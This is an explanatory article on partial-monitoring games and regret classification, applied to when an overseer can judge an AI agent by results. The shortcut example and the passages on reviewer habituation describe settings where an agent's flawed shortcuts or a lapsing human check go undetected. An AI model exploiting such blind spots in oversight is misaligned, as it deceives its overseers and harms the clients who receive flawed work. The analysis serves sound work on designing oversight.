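# Hopeless partial-monitoring games and the limits of overseeing an AI agent by its results

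## Games in which the player never sees its losses

A partial-monitoring game is a repeated decision problem in which the player sees some signal after each choice but never sees the resulting loss. These games are part of online learning, a field between machine learning and game theory that studies round-by-round decisions without a statistical model of what comes next. In an extreme example, based on a children's game, a player and an opponent each put down a penny, heads or tails, in a dark room. The player loses a point whenever the coins match, but nobody announces the score, and the player perceives only that the round is over. Lattimore (2022), in *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring*, calls the game "matching pennies in the dark" and credits it to the mathematician Vianney Perchet.

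If the opponent shows heads in every round, a player who always shows tails loses nothing. If the opponent always shows tails, the player loses nothing by always showing heads. The player observes the same thing against both opponents, so any rule for choosing, randomized or not, plays the same way against both. If the rule shows heads $m$ times on average over $T$ rounds, it loses an average of $m$ points to the first opponent and $T-m$ to the second. The larger of these is at least $T/2$, or 500 points in a thousand rounds. Tossing a fair coin each round gives an expected loss of exactly $T/2$, which is the best any rule can guarantee.

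### One round of play

The general game has a finite list of actions, a finite list of outcomes and two tables, each with one row per action and one column per outcome. The loss table $L$ gives the player's loss for each action and outcome, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, and the signal table $H$ gives what the player sees. In round $t$ the player picks an action $I_t$ while the environment, meaning everything outside the player's control, picks an outcome $J_t$. The player incurs the loss $L(I_t, J_t)$ without seeing it, then sees the signal $H(I_t, J_t)$.

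The player knows both tables before the first round, so it knows the loss of each action under each outcome. The only thing it isn't told is which outcome occurred. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019) note in *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* that a game's difficulty can therefore be determined from the tables alone, before anyone plays it. The signals are arbitrary symbols, and it matters only which outcomes produce the same symbol under a given action. The standard model also assumes that the sequence of outcomes is fixed before play starts, so the environment cannot react to the player's choices.

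Here, "outcome" means the hidden facts of a round, including whatever other people did. In everyday English the word means the visible product of a project, such as a success or a failure. That product is here called the "result", and the player learns it only if the signal contains it.

An overseer who judges an AI agent only by results that others helped produce is playing a game of this kind, because a good result can come from the agent's sound work or from someone else's repair of its bad work. The overseer can use the theory to determine when a long record of results can eventually correct a wrong verdict and when no record can.

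### Regret

Total loss is a poor score for a player, since an unlucky or hostile sequence of outcomes can make every action expensive. Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games*, therefore follow the usual practice and compare the player with the best constant strategy, meaning the single action that would have cost least if the player had repeated it in every round. The difference is the regret:

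$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} L(I_t, J_t) \;-\; \min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} L(i, J_t).$$

The benchmark must keep to one action for the whole game, but it is chosen afterward by someone who has the complete list of outcomes and so knows far more than the player ever does. Regret measures the player's losses only relative to this benchmark, so if every available action is bad, a player can have almost no regret and still lose heavily.

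Regret normally grows as the game goes on, and dividing it by $T$ gives the player's average shortfall per round. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, this average shrinks towards zero, and the player has learned to do as well per round as the best single action. The literature calls such a player Hannan consistent, after James Hannan, who designed the first method with this property for games in which the player sees everything. If regret grows in proportion to $T$, as it does in matching pennies in the dark, the average does not shrink, and the player does no better in later rounds than in the first.

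Theorists measure a game's difficulty by its minimax regret, which is the expected regret of the best possible algorithm against the sequence of outcomes that is worst for that algorithm.

### The four classes

The classification theorem sorts all games with finitely many actions and outcomes into four classes, in which the minimax regret is zero or grows like $\sqrt{T}$, $T^{2/3}$ or $T$. The table gives the average shortfall per round for each class, with all constant factors set to one.

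| Class | Minimax regret | Shortfall per round, $T$ = 10,000 | Shortfall per round, $T$ = 1,000,000 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | 0 | one action is best whatever happens |
| Easy | order $\sqrt{T}$ | 0.01 | 0.001 | tasting apples before sale |
| Hard | order $T^{2/3}$ | 0.046 | 0.01 | a spam filter that pays to ask |
| Hopeless | order $T$ | constant | the same constant | matching pennies in the dark |

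Trivial games need no learning, since the loss table already shows which action to repeat.

In the bandit, the standard easy game, the signal is the loss of the action taken. Apple tasting is also an easy game, though it gives less information. An orchard can sell each apple or taste it. It loses a point for selling a rotten apple or for tasting a healthy one, which it can then no longer sell. Only tasting reveals whether an apple is rotten. Tasting is also the right policy when most of the apples are rotten, so the action that gathers information may be the best one anyway.

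The spam filter can label a message as spam, label it as legitimate, or ask the user. It loses a point for a wrong label and for every question, so asking is never the best action. But the filter learns only by asking, which makes the game hard. Without the option to ask, the game is the same as matching pennies in the dark.

*On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) attributes the difference to information, which a player can get with little loss in an easy game, only with a large loss in a hard one and not at all in a hopeless one. A rough calculation shows where the theorem's exponents come from. Suppose that outcomes arrive at random with fixed frequencies, and that two actions differ by an average of $\Delta$ per round. Telling which is better takes about $1/\Delta^2$ informative rounds, for the same reason that a pollster needs four times the sample to halve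 the error. A player who never finds out can incur a regret of up to $T\Delta$ over $T$ rounds.

- In the spam game every informative round costs a fixed amount, so learning costs about $1/\Delta^2$. The worst gap for the player is the one at which learning and not learning cost the same. That happens at $\Delta = T^{-1/3}$, where both cost $T^{2/3}$.
- In apple tasting an informative round costs at most $\Delta$ more than the best action, so learning costs about $1/\Delta$. The two costs meet at $\Delta = T^{-1/2}$, and the regret is $\sqrt{T}$.
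- In the dark there are no informative rounds to buy. The cost $T\Delta$ remains, with $\Delta$ as large as the loss table allows.

Assuming random outcomes loses little generality, because Lattimore proved that random draws with fixed frequencies are enough to force the worst growth rate of regret in any game with finitely many actions. Regret in a hopeless game can therefore grow this fast without an adversary, if ordinary circumstances happen to produce outcomes with the wrong frequencies.

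A game can also change class when one number in its loss table changes. In *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018), the spam filter can ask for the true label by answering "don't know", which incurs a loss of $c$. The game is hard when $c$ is above one half, because a filter that knew the frequency of spam would always have a lower expected loss from guessing than from asking. It is easy when $c$ is above zero and at most one half, because asking is then sensible if spam and legitimate mail are about equally common. It is trivial when $c$ is zero.

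A game can be hopeless even when the player, unlike the one in the dark room, gets some information. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two actions and six outcomes. The first action has a loss of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 points, depending on the outcome, and the second has a loss of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 or 1. Whichever action the player takes, they can identify each of the first four outcomes from the signal, but they can't tell the fifth from the sixth. The game is hopeless even though the second action is better under both of those outcomes.

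The player cannot tell the fifth outcome from the sixth, and this is enough to make the game hopeless. Suppose that in every nine rounds the first outcome occurs four times and the fifth occurs five times. The player then loses 29 points per nine rounds with the first action and 34 with the second. If the sixth outcome replaces the fifth, the totals swap and the second action becomes the better choice. The player sees the same signals with the same frequencies in both cases, so it cannot learn which action is better. To choose correctly, it would need to know how much better the second action is in the rounds it cannot tell apart. In a hopeless game, the player cannot work out some difference of this kind, however it combines its signals.

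The theorem describes rates of growth, but the constants also matter in practice. For easy games without certain ties between actions, Lattimore and Szepesvári's 2019 paper gives a guarantee of $2mk^{3/2}\sqrt{3T\ln k}$, where $k$ is the number of actions and $m$ is the largest number of different signals any one action can produce. In apple tasting both are 2, so the guarantee over a million apples is about 16,300 points, or 0.016 per apple. That is sixteen times the figure in the table, but it still shrinks as the game goes on. In a hopeless game the loss per round does not shrink, and the constant affects only its size.

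### How the theorem came together

The study of these games began in economics. *Minimizing Regret* (Rustichini, 1999) considered repeated games in which a player cannot see the opponent's action, only a random signal that depends on both players' actions. Its definition of regret is more lenient than the one above because it requires the player to do only as well as a player who knew the signal frequencies could guarantee.

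The finite game with two tables came from computer science and was motivated by practical problems. The technical report *Discrete Prediction Games with Arbitrary Feedback and Loss* (Piccolboni and Schindelhauer, 2000) starts with a server that must choose how fast to send data when the only feedback is whether the link became congested. Its second case is a factory that can check an item only by destroying it. Earlier work had mostly taken the feedback to be the reward itself, and Piccolboni and Schindelhauer considered separating the two their most notable step. The conference paper of the same title (Piccolboni and Schindelhauer, 2001) contains the first version of the dividing line between hopeless games and the rest. For any pair of tables, either some algorithm keeps regret to about $T^{3/4}$, or every algorithm has linear regret on some sequence. Later work was nearly all about classifying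 the games that are not hopeless.

In *Regret minimization under partial monitoring*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2006) improved the rate from $T^{3/4}$ to $T^{2/3}$ for every game in which learning is possible, and showed that for some games this is the best rate. Many games were known to allow $\sqrt{T}$, but they left open which ones. Antos and colleagues then classified almost all games with two outcomes as trivial, easy, hard or hopeless. Bartók and colleagues (2014) extended the classification to any finite number of outcomes. They covered every game with randomly drawn outcomes, but for arbitrary sequences they excluded "degenerate" games, which contain duplicate actions or actions that can tie for best but are never the only best choice. Such actions may still provide the information that makes a game hard rather than hopeless. In *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2019), Lattimore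 and Szepesvári dealt with these cases and corrected several errors in earlier proofs, which completed the classification for arbitrary sequences.

Researchers have since extended the framework to larger settings. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) proves a four-class theorem for games with finitely many actions in which losses and signals are linear functions of an unknown vector. It leaves the case of continuous actions open. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) keeps the same protocol, in which the player does not see the loss and the signal generally differs from it. Algorithm designers usually exclude hopeless games by assumption, as *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026) does, which is reasonable when the goal is an algorithm that learns.

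The gaps between the classes depend on the list of outcomes being finite. Lattimore showed that if the list may be infinite, then for every exponent from 1/2 to 1 there is a game whose minimax regret grows at roughly that power of $T$. Some of those games are learnable in principle, but so slowly that a player would hardly notice any improvement in a realistic number of rounds.

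## Writing an oversight arrangement down as a game

The classification theorem applies to a pair of tables, which an analyst has to write for the oversight arrangement. Changing one number can move the game into another class, so much of the judgment in an analysis goes into writing the tables, and later calculations cannot correct a bad one.

*Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* gives an example of a finished pair. A service answers questions with two language models, a weak one that adds almost no loss and a strong one that adds a loss of 1 point per query. The weak model drafts an answer to every question, and the service then either sends the draft to the user or queries the strong model instead. The hidden outcome is whether the two answers would agree, and the paper treats the strong model as always correct. Sending a wrong draft adds a loss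 of more than 1 point, say 4.

| | Answers agree | Answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Send the draft | loss 0, signal "sent" | loss 4, signal "sent" |
| Query the strong model | loss 1, signal "agree" | loss 1, signal "differ" |

This is the apple tasting game with the strong model's answer in place of the taste. An overseer can build tables like these by listing the actions, then the outcomes, then the losses and signals. The actions come before the outcomes because each outcome has to determine the loss and signal for every action.

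### Actions and outcomes

The actions are what the overseer can choose in a round, such as which version of an agent to run, whether to approve a piece of work, or whom to send it back to. The list should include actions that are never the best choice, like the spam filter's question to the user, because they may be the only source of information. It should leave out inspections that nobody has time to carry out. The overseer has to act before seeing the signal, so a decision that depends on how a job turns out goes on the list as a plan, such as "if this job fails, send it back to the agent".

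The agent's conduct is part of the action if the overseer picks the agent's policy, and part of the hidden outcome if the agent decides for itself. A modeler can also make the agent a second player with its own private knowledge, as Tong (2026) does in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. The robot knows from its sensors whether the shelf is sound, but its human operator does not. The grab is worth 430 points if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged. At a 30% chance of damage, the grab gains 49 points on average, so an operator who knows only the odds allows it even if the robot asks for a decision. This kind of game can show when an overseer would believe an agent's warning. Partial monitoring cannot show this, but it requires no assumption about what the agent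 wants, which helps when the overseer is unsure what that is.

An outcome determines the loss and signal of every action, including those the overseer did not take. It therefore describes the partner's behavior as a disposition ("would catch a flaw if there were one"). Describing it as an event ("caught a flaw") would leave a cell blank whenever the agent's work had no flaw. A disposition can also describe a partner who reacts to the agent's work within the round.

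The list of outcomes can become long. In the simplest bandit, each of $k$ actions either succeeds or fails, and an outcome specifies which actions would succeed and which would fail. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* counts $2^k$ outcomes, which is 1,024 for ten actions and more than a million for twenty. But the relevant information reduces to $2k$ quantities, which are how often each action would succeed and how often it would fail. An overseer can also shorten the list by merging any two outcomes that have the same losses and the same signals under every action.

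Outcomes that assign fault need more care. In a study of failures in teams of AI agents, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls an error decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If a failure has several decisive errors, the earliest is blamed. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) doubts that there is always a single culprit. In up to about 60% of cases, its three expert annotators disagreed about which step caused the failure. In one illustration, one analyst expects the team to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code.

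An overseer is safer defining fault by what a correction would achieve than by which error came first. Blaming the earliest error would hide the cases where correcting either party would have saved the job, which are a separate outcome. There is also a case for keeping the outcomes coarse, so that they identify the faulty agent but not the faulty step. An overseer who only has to decide whom to correct doesn't need the step, and every method compared in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) was markedly worse at finding the step than at finding the agent.

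### Losses and signals

The loss measures how bad an action is under an outcome, whether or not anyone notices. Regret compares actions with each other, so adding the same amount to every action's loss under some outcome changes nothing. The overseer therefore only has to judge how much worse one action would have been than another, not how bad a failed job is in itself. In the routing game, where sending a wrong draft has a loss of 4 and querying the strong model has a loss of 1, querying is better when more than a quarter of the drafts are wrong. If the loss for a wrong draft were 1 or less, sending the draft would always be best and the game would be trivial.

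The most consequential choice is whether to set the loss equal to the visible result. Tong's operator does this. She values only what she can see, such as a toppled stack or a faster pick, so she can learn from repeated rounds whether the robot's proposals are harmful. This is reasonable when the results include everything the overseer cares about. When work can be accepted and still do harm, this choice makes the game formally learnable, but the overseer would only be learning which policy gets the most work accepted.

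The signal table contains only what reaches the overseer, which may be much less than the overseer could find out in principle. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a review of research on human oversight, describes the records of an agent's work as long, dense and produced faster than people can read them. An agent's own reports may also conceal failures. Even specialists need time to read the records. Zhang and colleagues' three experts spent 84 hours on 184 failures, about 27 minutes per failure, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the verdicts. A log that nobody reads is therefore not a signal, but reading it can be modelled as a separate action whose loss includes the reader's time.

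Each cell of the table holds one symbol, so modeling a check that sometimes errs requires separate outcomes for when it works and when it doesn't. Even if the overseer knows that the check misses 10% of flaws, the two tables have no place for that number, and a worst-case calculation allows any rate of misses. The overseer can account for the known rate by restricting the outcome frequencies it considers possible. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* shows how much such restrictions can matter with a game that has two actions and only one signal. With the same tables, the player has zero regret under one set of possible worlds, while every player has linear regret under a wider set.

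### A shared result that is also the loss

The following three games are small illustrations and do not come from the literature. In each, an AI agent drafts translations, a human partner edits them, and an overseer hears only how the client responds.

In the choice example, the overseer chooses between two policies for the agent, literal drafts and free drafts. A literal draft succeeds only if the partner polishes its style, and a free draft only if the partner checks its accuracy. On some days the partner does neither, and the translation fails with either policy. The overseer cares only whether the translation succeeds, so the visible failure is the loss.

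| | Partner polishes style | Partner checks accuracy | Partner does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal draft | loss 0, success | loss 1, failure | loss 1, failure |
| Free draft | loss 1, failure | loss 0, success | loss 1, failure |

When a literal draft fails, the overseer can't tell whether the partner checked accuracy or did nothing. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that two causes contribute to one result and can't be separated by looking at it. The overseer can still compare the two policies without knowing what caused each failure. Suppose the partner polishes in 50% of rounds, checks in 30% and does neither in 20%. Literal drafts then fail 50% of the time and free drafts 70% of the time. The overseer can observe both rates by trying both policies, and the difference between the rates is the difference in loss between the policies. After a hundred rounds with each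 policy, a difference of 20 percentage points is about three times its standard error.

While it is still learning, the overseer should pick the policy for each round at random. If it used literal drafts on weekdays and free drafts at weekends, a partner who behaved differently at weekends would bias the comparison. With random picks, the overseer can also use the two success rates to work out how often the partner polished, checked or did neither. Literal drafts succeed only when the partner polishes and free drafts only when the partner checks, so success rates of 50% and 30% mean the partner did neither in 20% of rounds, even if the overseer cannot explain any individual failure.

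The same holds however many hidden causes there are. Bartók and colleagues show that every game in which the signal is the loss satisfies the condition for regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ or better, since the average signal under an action is its average loss. Confounding alone therefore doesn't make a game hopeless, and a shared result is harmless if it is the loss. However, the overseer learns only about the present partnership. It can tell from the record that literal drafts work better with this partner, but not which policy would be better with a new partner who always checks accuracy.

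### Results that leave the loss open

In the shortcut example, the overseer decides whether the agent works properly or takes a shortcut that leaves a flaw in the draft. Proper work takes time, so it has a loss of 0.3 in every round. A shortcut has a loss of 0 if the partner would catch and repair the flaw, and 1 if the partner would miss it. The client cannot read the original text and accepts every translation.

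| | Partner would catch a flaw | Partner would miss a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Proper work | loss 0.3, accepted | loss 0.3, accepted |
| Shortcut | loss 0, accepted | loss 1, accepted |

The shortcut is the better policy if the partner would miss fewer than 30% of flaws. Its average loss is 0.1 with a partner who misses 10% and 0.5 with a partner who misses half. In both cases, a thousand rounds produce a thousand acceptances. In the routing game, sending the draft is equally uninformative, but the service can pay for the strong model's answer and learn from that. The overseer has no informative action, because proper work gives the partner no flaw to catch or miss. The game has the same structure as matching pennies in the dark, but with different losses.

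The zero in the table depends on whose losses the overseer counts. If it counts the partner's repair work as a loss of 0.1 per flaw, the shortcut is better only when the partner misses fewer than about 22% of flaws. If each repair counts as 0.3 or more, proper work is never worse than the shortcut and the game is trivial. If repairs count as zero, an overseer who is sure that the partner misses fewer than 30% of flaws can choose the shortcut without any signal.

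In the blame example, translations sometimes fail, and the overseer plans to send any failed job back to either the agent or the partner for correction. The loss is 0 if the job goes to the party at fault and 1 if it goes to the other party. When neither is at fault, the translation is fine and both plans have a loss of 1/2, though any other number would work if it were the same for both. A corrected job goes directly to the client, who does not report back, so the overseer knows only whether the original job failed.

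| | Agent at fault | Partner at fault | Neither at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| If it fails, correct the agent | loss 0, fail | loss 1, fail | loss 1/2, fine |
| If it fails, correct the partner | loss 1, fail | loss 0, fail | loss 1/2, fine |

The overseer can measure the failure rate as precisely as it likes, but the two plans differ only when a job fails, and then the signal is the same whoever was at fault. If 40% of jobs fail, the agent may be at fault in 30% of all jobs and the partner in 10%, or the other way round. The table leaves out failures that either correction would have repaired and failures that neither would have. Adding them would not help the overseer choose, since the two plans would have equal losses in both cases. In games this small, a reader can see whether the signals suffice by inspecting the table, but larger tables need a calculation.

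### What the model assumes

The assumption that the overseer knows both tables is doubtful for a real agent, because the list of outcomes is probably incomplete. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers build agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all their possible failures in advance. Omitting an outcome can make the analysis too optimistic, because adding one gives the environment another choice, and the worst-case regret can then rise but never fall. In the earlier game with six outcomes, an overseer who overlooked the sixth would have called the game easy, because the signal identifies each of the other five. Including an impossible outcome can make the analysis too pessimistic. Omitting an action can do the same if that action would supply information the others don't. A wrong loss can cause either error.

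Methods that use information about each task need a further assumption. In *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation*, the overseer sees a context before acting, such as features of the user's question, and uses it to estimate how likely each outcome is. The paper's guarantees hold only if the true relationship between contexts and outcomes is among the candidates the method considers. Otherwise, an overseer who relies on the guarantees is again too optimistic.

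Past actions cannot influence outcomes in the model, so a partner can react to the agent's current work but not to earlier rounds. Real partners probably react to their experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. The reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, and their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months. The study did not measure the quality of the agents' code, so the reviewers may have had good reason to relax.

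Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid testers in which experimenters planted a clearly dangerous command in one permission request per session. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Better code cannot explain this decline, because the experimenters planted the commands. Anthropic was promoting an automated check as a replacement for such requests, so it had an interest in the result. Workload may also change what partners do. At the company described in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), AI-written changes grew to about 90% of all code changes, and the load per reviewer doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Automated review expanded over the same period, and developers reverted changes at a stable rate.

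Reactions like these make ordinary regret misleading. Suppose the partner in the shortcut example catches 90% of flaws while they are rare, but falls behind and catches only 20% if the agent takes the shortcut all the time. An overseer who always requires proper work loses 0.3 per round. Ordinary regret compares this with the loss of 0.1 from taking the shortcut while the partner still catches 90% of flaws, so proper work appears to lose an unnecessary 0.2 per round. But taking the shortcut every round would have lost 0.8 per round. If instead flawless work makes the partner careless and frequent flaws keep the partner alert, ordinary regret makes proper work look too good.

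Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a measure that avoids this problem, called policy regret. Let $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ be the loss in round $t$ after the actions $x_1$ to $x_t$. With $X_t$ for the player's actual action, policy regret is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right] \;-\; \min_y \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

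Policy regret compares the overseer's loss with what it would have been if the overseer had taken action $y$ from the start, including everyone's reactions to it. By this measure, even a bandit game can be unlearnable. For example, a partner might stop cooperating for good if the overseer opens with a particular action. The overseer then loses 1 point in every later round, whatever it does. Ordinary regret is zero because all actions lead to the same loss in each round, but policy regret grows linearly with the number of rounds.

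Learning is possible again if the partner remembers only a limited number of rounds. The overseer can hold each action for longer than that and judge it by its average loss. Arora and colleagues proved that this turns an algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ into one with policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) achieves policy regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ for a broader class of games with hidden states. That result requires an opponent whose memory is limited or fades and who responds gradually to changes in the player's policy. It also assumes that observations are informative enough to reveal the relevant differences within a few steps.

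A hopeless verdict is more robust than a learnable one when the partner may react to past actions. *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (2018) notes that any lower bound on regret against an environment that ignores past actions is also a lower bound on policy regret when reactions are possible. A hopeless game therefore stays hopeless, because the partner may not react at all. If the overseer knows how the partner reacts, however, the reaction may provide information. In the blame example, if each correction improves the later work of whoever receives it, the overseer could correct only the agent for a month and see whether failures become rarer. The original tables exclude this information, so their verdict would be too pessimistic. An agent in training also reacts to the past, since it adapts to what the overseer rewards.

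Regret is measured against the best single fixed action, which can be a low standard. If the partner in the choice example polishes on odd days and checks accuracy on even days, each policy fails half the time. An overseer who always chose literal drafts would have zero regret, while one who matched the policy to the day would have no failures. Where something visible predicts the partner's behavior, the overseer can measure regret against the best action for each context, as *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* does. A hopeless game remains hopeless under this stricter standard. Updates to the agent cause a different problem, because a policy may keep the same name while the system behind it changes. All four of the agents that Yu and colleagues analyzed individually received updates during 2025. The best record over such a year may come from a version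 that is no longer in use.

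## Testing whether the signals are enough

The calculation for larger tables determines whether a game has global observability, without which it is hopeless. A game has global observability if the overseer can work out the loss differences that matter from the signal frequencies of all actions together.

### The procedure

1. List the candidates. An action is a candidate if, for some mix of outcome frequencies, its average loss is lower than that of every other action, ignoring exact duplicates. If only one candidate remains, the game is trivial and no test is necessary.
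2. Write a signal matrix for every action, including those that are not candidates. It has a row for each signal and a column for each outcome, with a 1 where the outcome produces the signal and a 0 elsewhere.
3. Stack all the signal matrices into one tall table.
4. For each pair of candidates, subtract one loss row from the other and check whether the difference is a weighted sum of the stacked rows. Weights may be negative. If every pair passes, the game is globally observable. If any pair fails, the game is hopeless.

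The first step has to compare each action with all the others together, because comparing actions two at a time can miss an action that is never best. Suppose the spam filter loses 0.6 points whenever it asks the user and a full point whenever it applies a wrong label. Neither label is better than asking under both outcomes. But whatever the share of spam, one of the two labels has an average loss of at most 0.5, so asking is never best. Linear programming, a standard method for optimizing a weighted sum under linear constraints, can find such actions. The method of Bartók and colleagues solves $N+N^2$ linear programs for $N$ actions, which is 110 for ten actions.

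The signals from asking stay in the stack even though asking is not a candidate. The two labels produce a single uninformative signal, with the row (1, 1). Asking adds the row (1, 0) for spam and (0, 1) for legitimate mail. The loss difference between the two labels is (−1, 1), which is the row for legitimate mail minus the row for spam. Without the rows for asking, the game would have looked hopeless.

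In the fourth step, a computer can compare ranks. The rank of a table is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. If appending the loss difference to the stack raises the rank, the pair fails.

The answer differs between the choice and blame examples even though their loss differences are identical. In the choice example, the overseer picks literal or free drafts and sees whether the translation succeeds.

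| Choice example | Partner polishes style | Partner checks accuracy | Partner does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal draft, success | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Literal draft, failure | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Free draft, success | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Free draft, failure | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Loss difference, literal minus free** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is the third row minus the first, so the game passes the test. In the blame example, each plan is a choice of whom to correct, and the overseer sees only whether the job failed. Both plans have the same signal matrix, so the table shows it once.

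| Blame example | Agent at fault | Partner at fault | Neither at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either plan, fail | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Either plan, fine | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Loss difference, correct agent minus correct partner** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Any weighted sum of the two signal rows has the same number in its first two columns. The loss difference has −1 and 1 in those columns, so no weighted sum can equal it, and the game is hopeless. In the shortcut example, the client accepts every translation, so the only signal row is (1, 1). The loss difference between proper work and the shortcut is (0.3, −0.7), which is not a multiple of (1, 1), so this game is hopeless too.

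### From signal frequencies to a loss difference

Let $p$ be the list of outcome frequencies, $\ell_i$ the loss row of action $i$, and $S_a$ the signal matrix of action $a$. Then $S_a p$ is the list of signal frequencies under action $a$. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* explains that an action can help distinguish two possible lists of outcome frequencies only if those lists lead to different signal frequencies under that action.

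If a pair of candidates passes the test, there are weights $w_a$ for which

$$\ell_i-\ell_j=\sum_a S_a^{\top}w_a, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad (\ell_i-\ell_j)\cdot p=\sum_a w_a\cdot(S_a p).$$

The left side of the second equation is the average loss difference, which the overseer never sees. The right side contains only signal frequencies, which the overseer can measure, and weights, which it can calculate from the tables. In the choice example, the average loss of literal drafts minus that of free drafts equals the success rate of free drafts minus that of literal drafts. If free drafts succeed 30% of the time and literal drafts 50%, the difference is −0.2, so literal drafts are better. The weights are not unique, since the overseer could also subtract the failure rate of free drafts from that of literal drafts and get −0.2 again.

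This also works when the outcomes follow no fixed frequencies, as long as the overseer picks its actions at random. Lattimore and Szepesvári divide the weight of each observed signal by the probability of the action that produced it. If the overseer in the choice example tosses a fair coin, it records +2 for a successful free draft, −2 for a successful literal draft and 0 for any failure. On a day when the partner polishes style, the overseer records −2 or 0 with equal probability, and the average is −1, the true loss difference for that day. A partner whose habits drift over the year therefore doesn't bias the running average. But if the overseer tries free drafts in one round in ten, each successful free draft counts as +10, and the estimate becomes much noisier.

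Global observability concerns differences in loss, which a player may be able to learn without learning any of the losses themselves. Lattimore and Szepesvári give an example with two actions and four outcomes. The first action loses 1, 1/2, 1/2 or 0 points, and the second loses 1/2, 1, 0 or 1/2. Both actions produce one signal under the first and third outcomes and another under the second and fourth. After the first signal, the player knows that the first action lost 1/2 point more than the second, but not whether it lost 1 point or 1/2. An overseer in this position could learn which of two agents is better without learning whether either is good.

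### Shifts that no signal reveals

The test has an equivalent form that is often easier to use when a game fails. The analyst looks for a shift, meaning a list $v$ of changes to the outcome frequencies, that leaves every signal frequency unchanged but changes the loss difference:

$$S_a v=0 \text{ for every action } a, \qquad (\ell_i-\ell_j)\cdot v\neq 0.$$

The changes in $v$ add up to zero, because every outcome produces exactly one signal under each action. A standard fact of linear algebra implies that a pair of candidates has either a set of weights or a shift of this kind, but never both.

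In the blame example, moving 20% of all jobs from the first column to the second turns fault rates of 30% and 10% into 10% and 30%. The failure rate stays the same, but the loss difference changes from −0.2 to 0.2. In the shortcut example, the shift replaces flaws the partner would catch with flaws the partner would miss. The choice example has no such shift, because the two success rates determine all three outcome frequencies.

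The overseer can also use a shift to justify calling a game hopeless to people who don't want to read a rank calculation, by showing them two possible years with identical records but different best policies.

If any pair of candidates fails, there are outcome frequencies at which a shift changes not only a loss difference but also which action is best. Two candidates are neighbors if, for some mix that includes every outcome, they tie for best and all other candidates are worse. If the failing pair are neighbors, even a small shift from such a tie makes the first candidate better, and the opposite shift makes the second better. If they are not neighbors, a chain of neighbors connects them, and their loss difference is the sum of the differences along the chain. A shift that changes the sum must change at least one of its terms, so some pair of neighbors fails too. Lattimore and Szepesvári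 use the same chains to estimate the loss difference between any two candidates from the differences between neighbors.

### The six-outcome game

A game is hopeless if two outcomes call for different actions and the overseer can't tell them apart. The loss difference between their best actions is negative in one outcome's column and positive in the other's, while every stacked row has equal entries in the two columns, so no combination of those rows can equal it. The blame and shortcut examples both fail the test in this way. But a game can be hopeless without any such pair of outcomes, so looking for pairs can't replace the full test.

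In the six-outcome game of Bartók and colleagues, the first action loses 1 to 6 points and the second 6 to 1. Subtracting the first row from the second gives

$$\ell_2-\ell_1=(5,\,3,\,1,\,-1,\,-3,\,-5).$$

Only the last two outcomes share a signal, so each action's signal matrix has four rows with a single 1 and a fifth row (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1). Every weighted sum of these rows has equal numbers in the last two columns. The loss difference has −3 and −5 in those columns, so it can't be a weighted sum of the rows, and the game fails the test. The shift moves rounds from the fifth outcome to the sixth, and each 1% of rounds moved increases the second action's advantage by 0.02 points per round.

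Whether the second action is better by 3 points or by 5 matters only because other outcomes favor the first action. Suppose that only the first outcome and the two ambiguous ones occur, and let $q$ be the share of rounds with the ambiguous signal. If the fifth outcome produces all of those signals, the loss difference is $5-8q$, and the second action is better when $q$ is above 62.5%. If the sixth produces them all, the difference is $5-10q$, and the second action is better when $q$ is above 50%. A player who sees the ambiguous signal in 40% of rounds can therefore be sure that the first action is better, and one who sees it in 70% can be sure of the second. Between 50% and 62.5%, either action could be better. Hopelessness describes the worst case, so a player in a hopeless game may still see frequencies that show which action is better.

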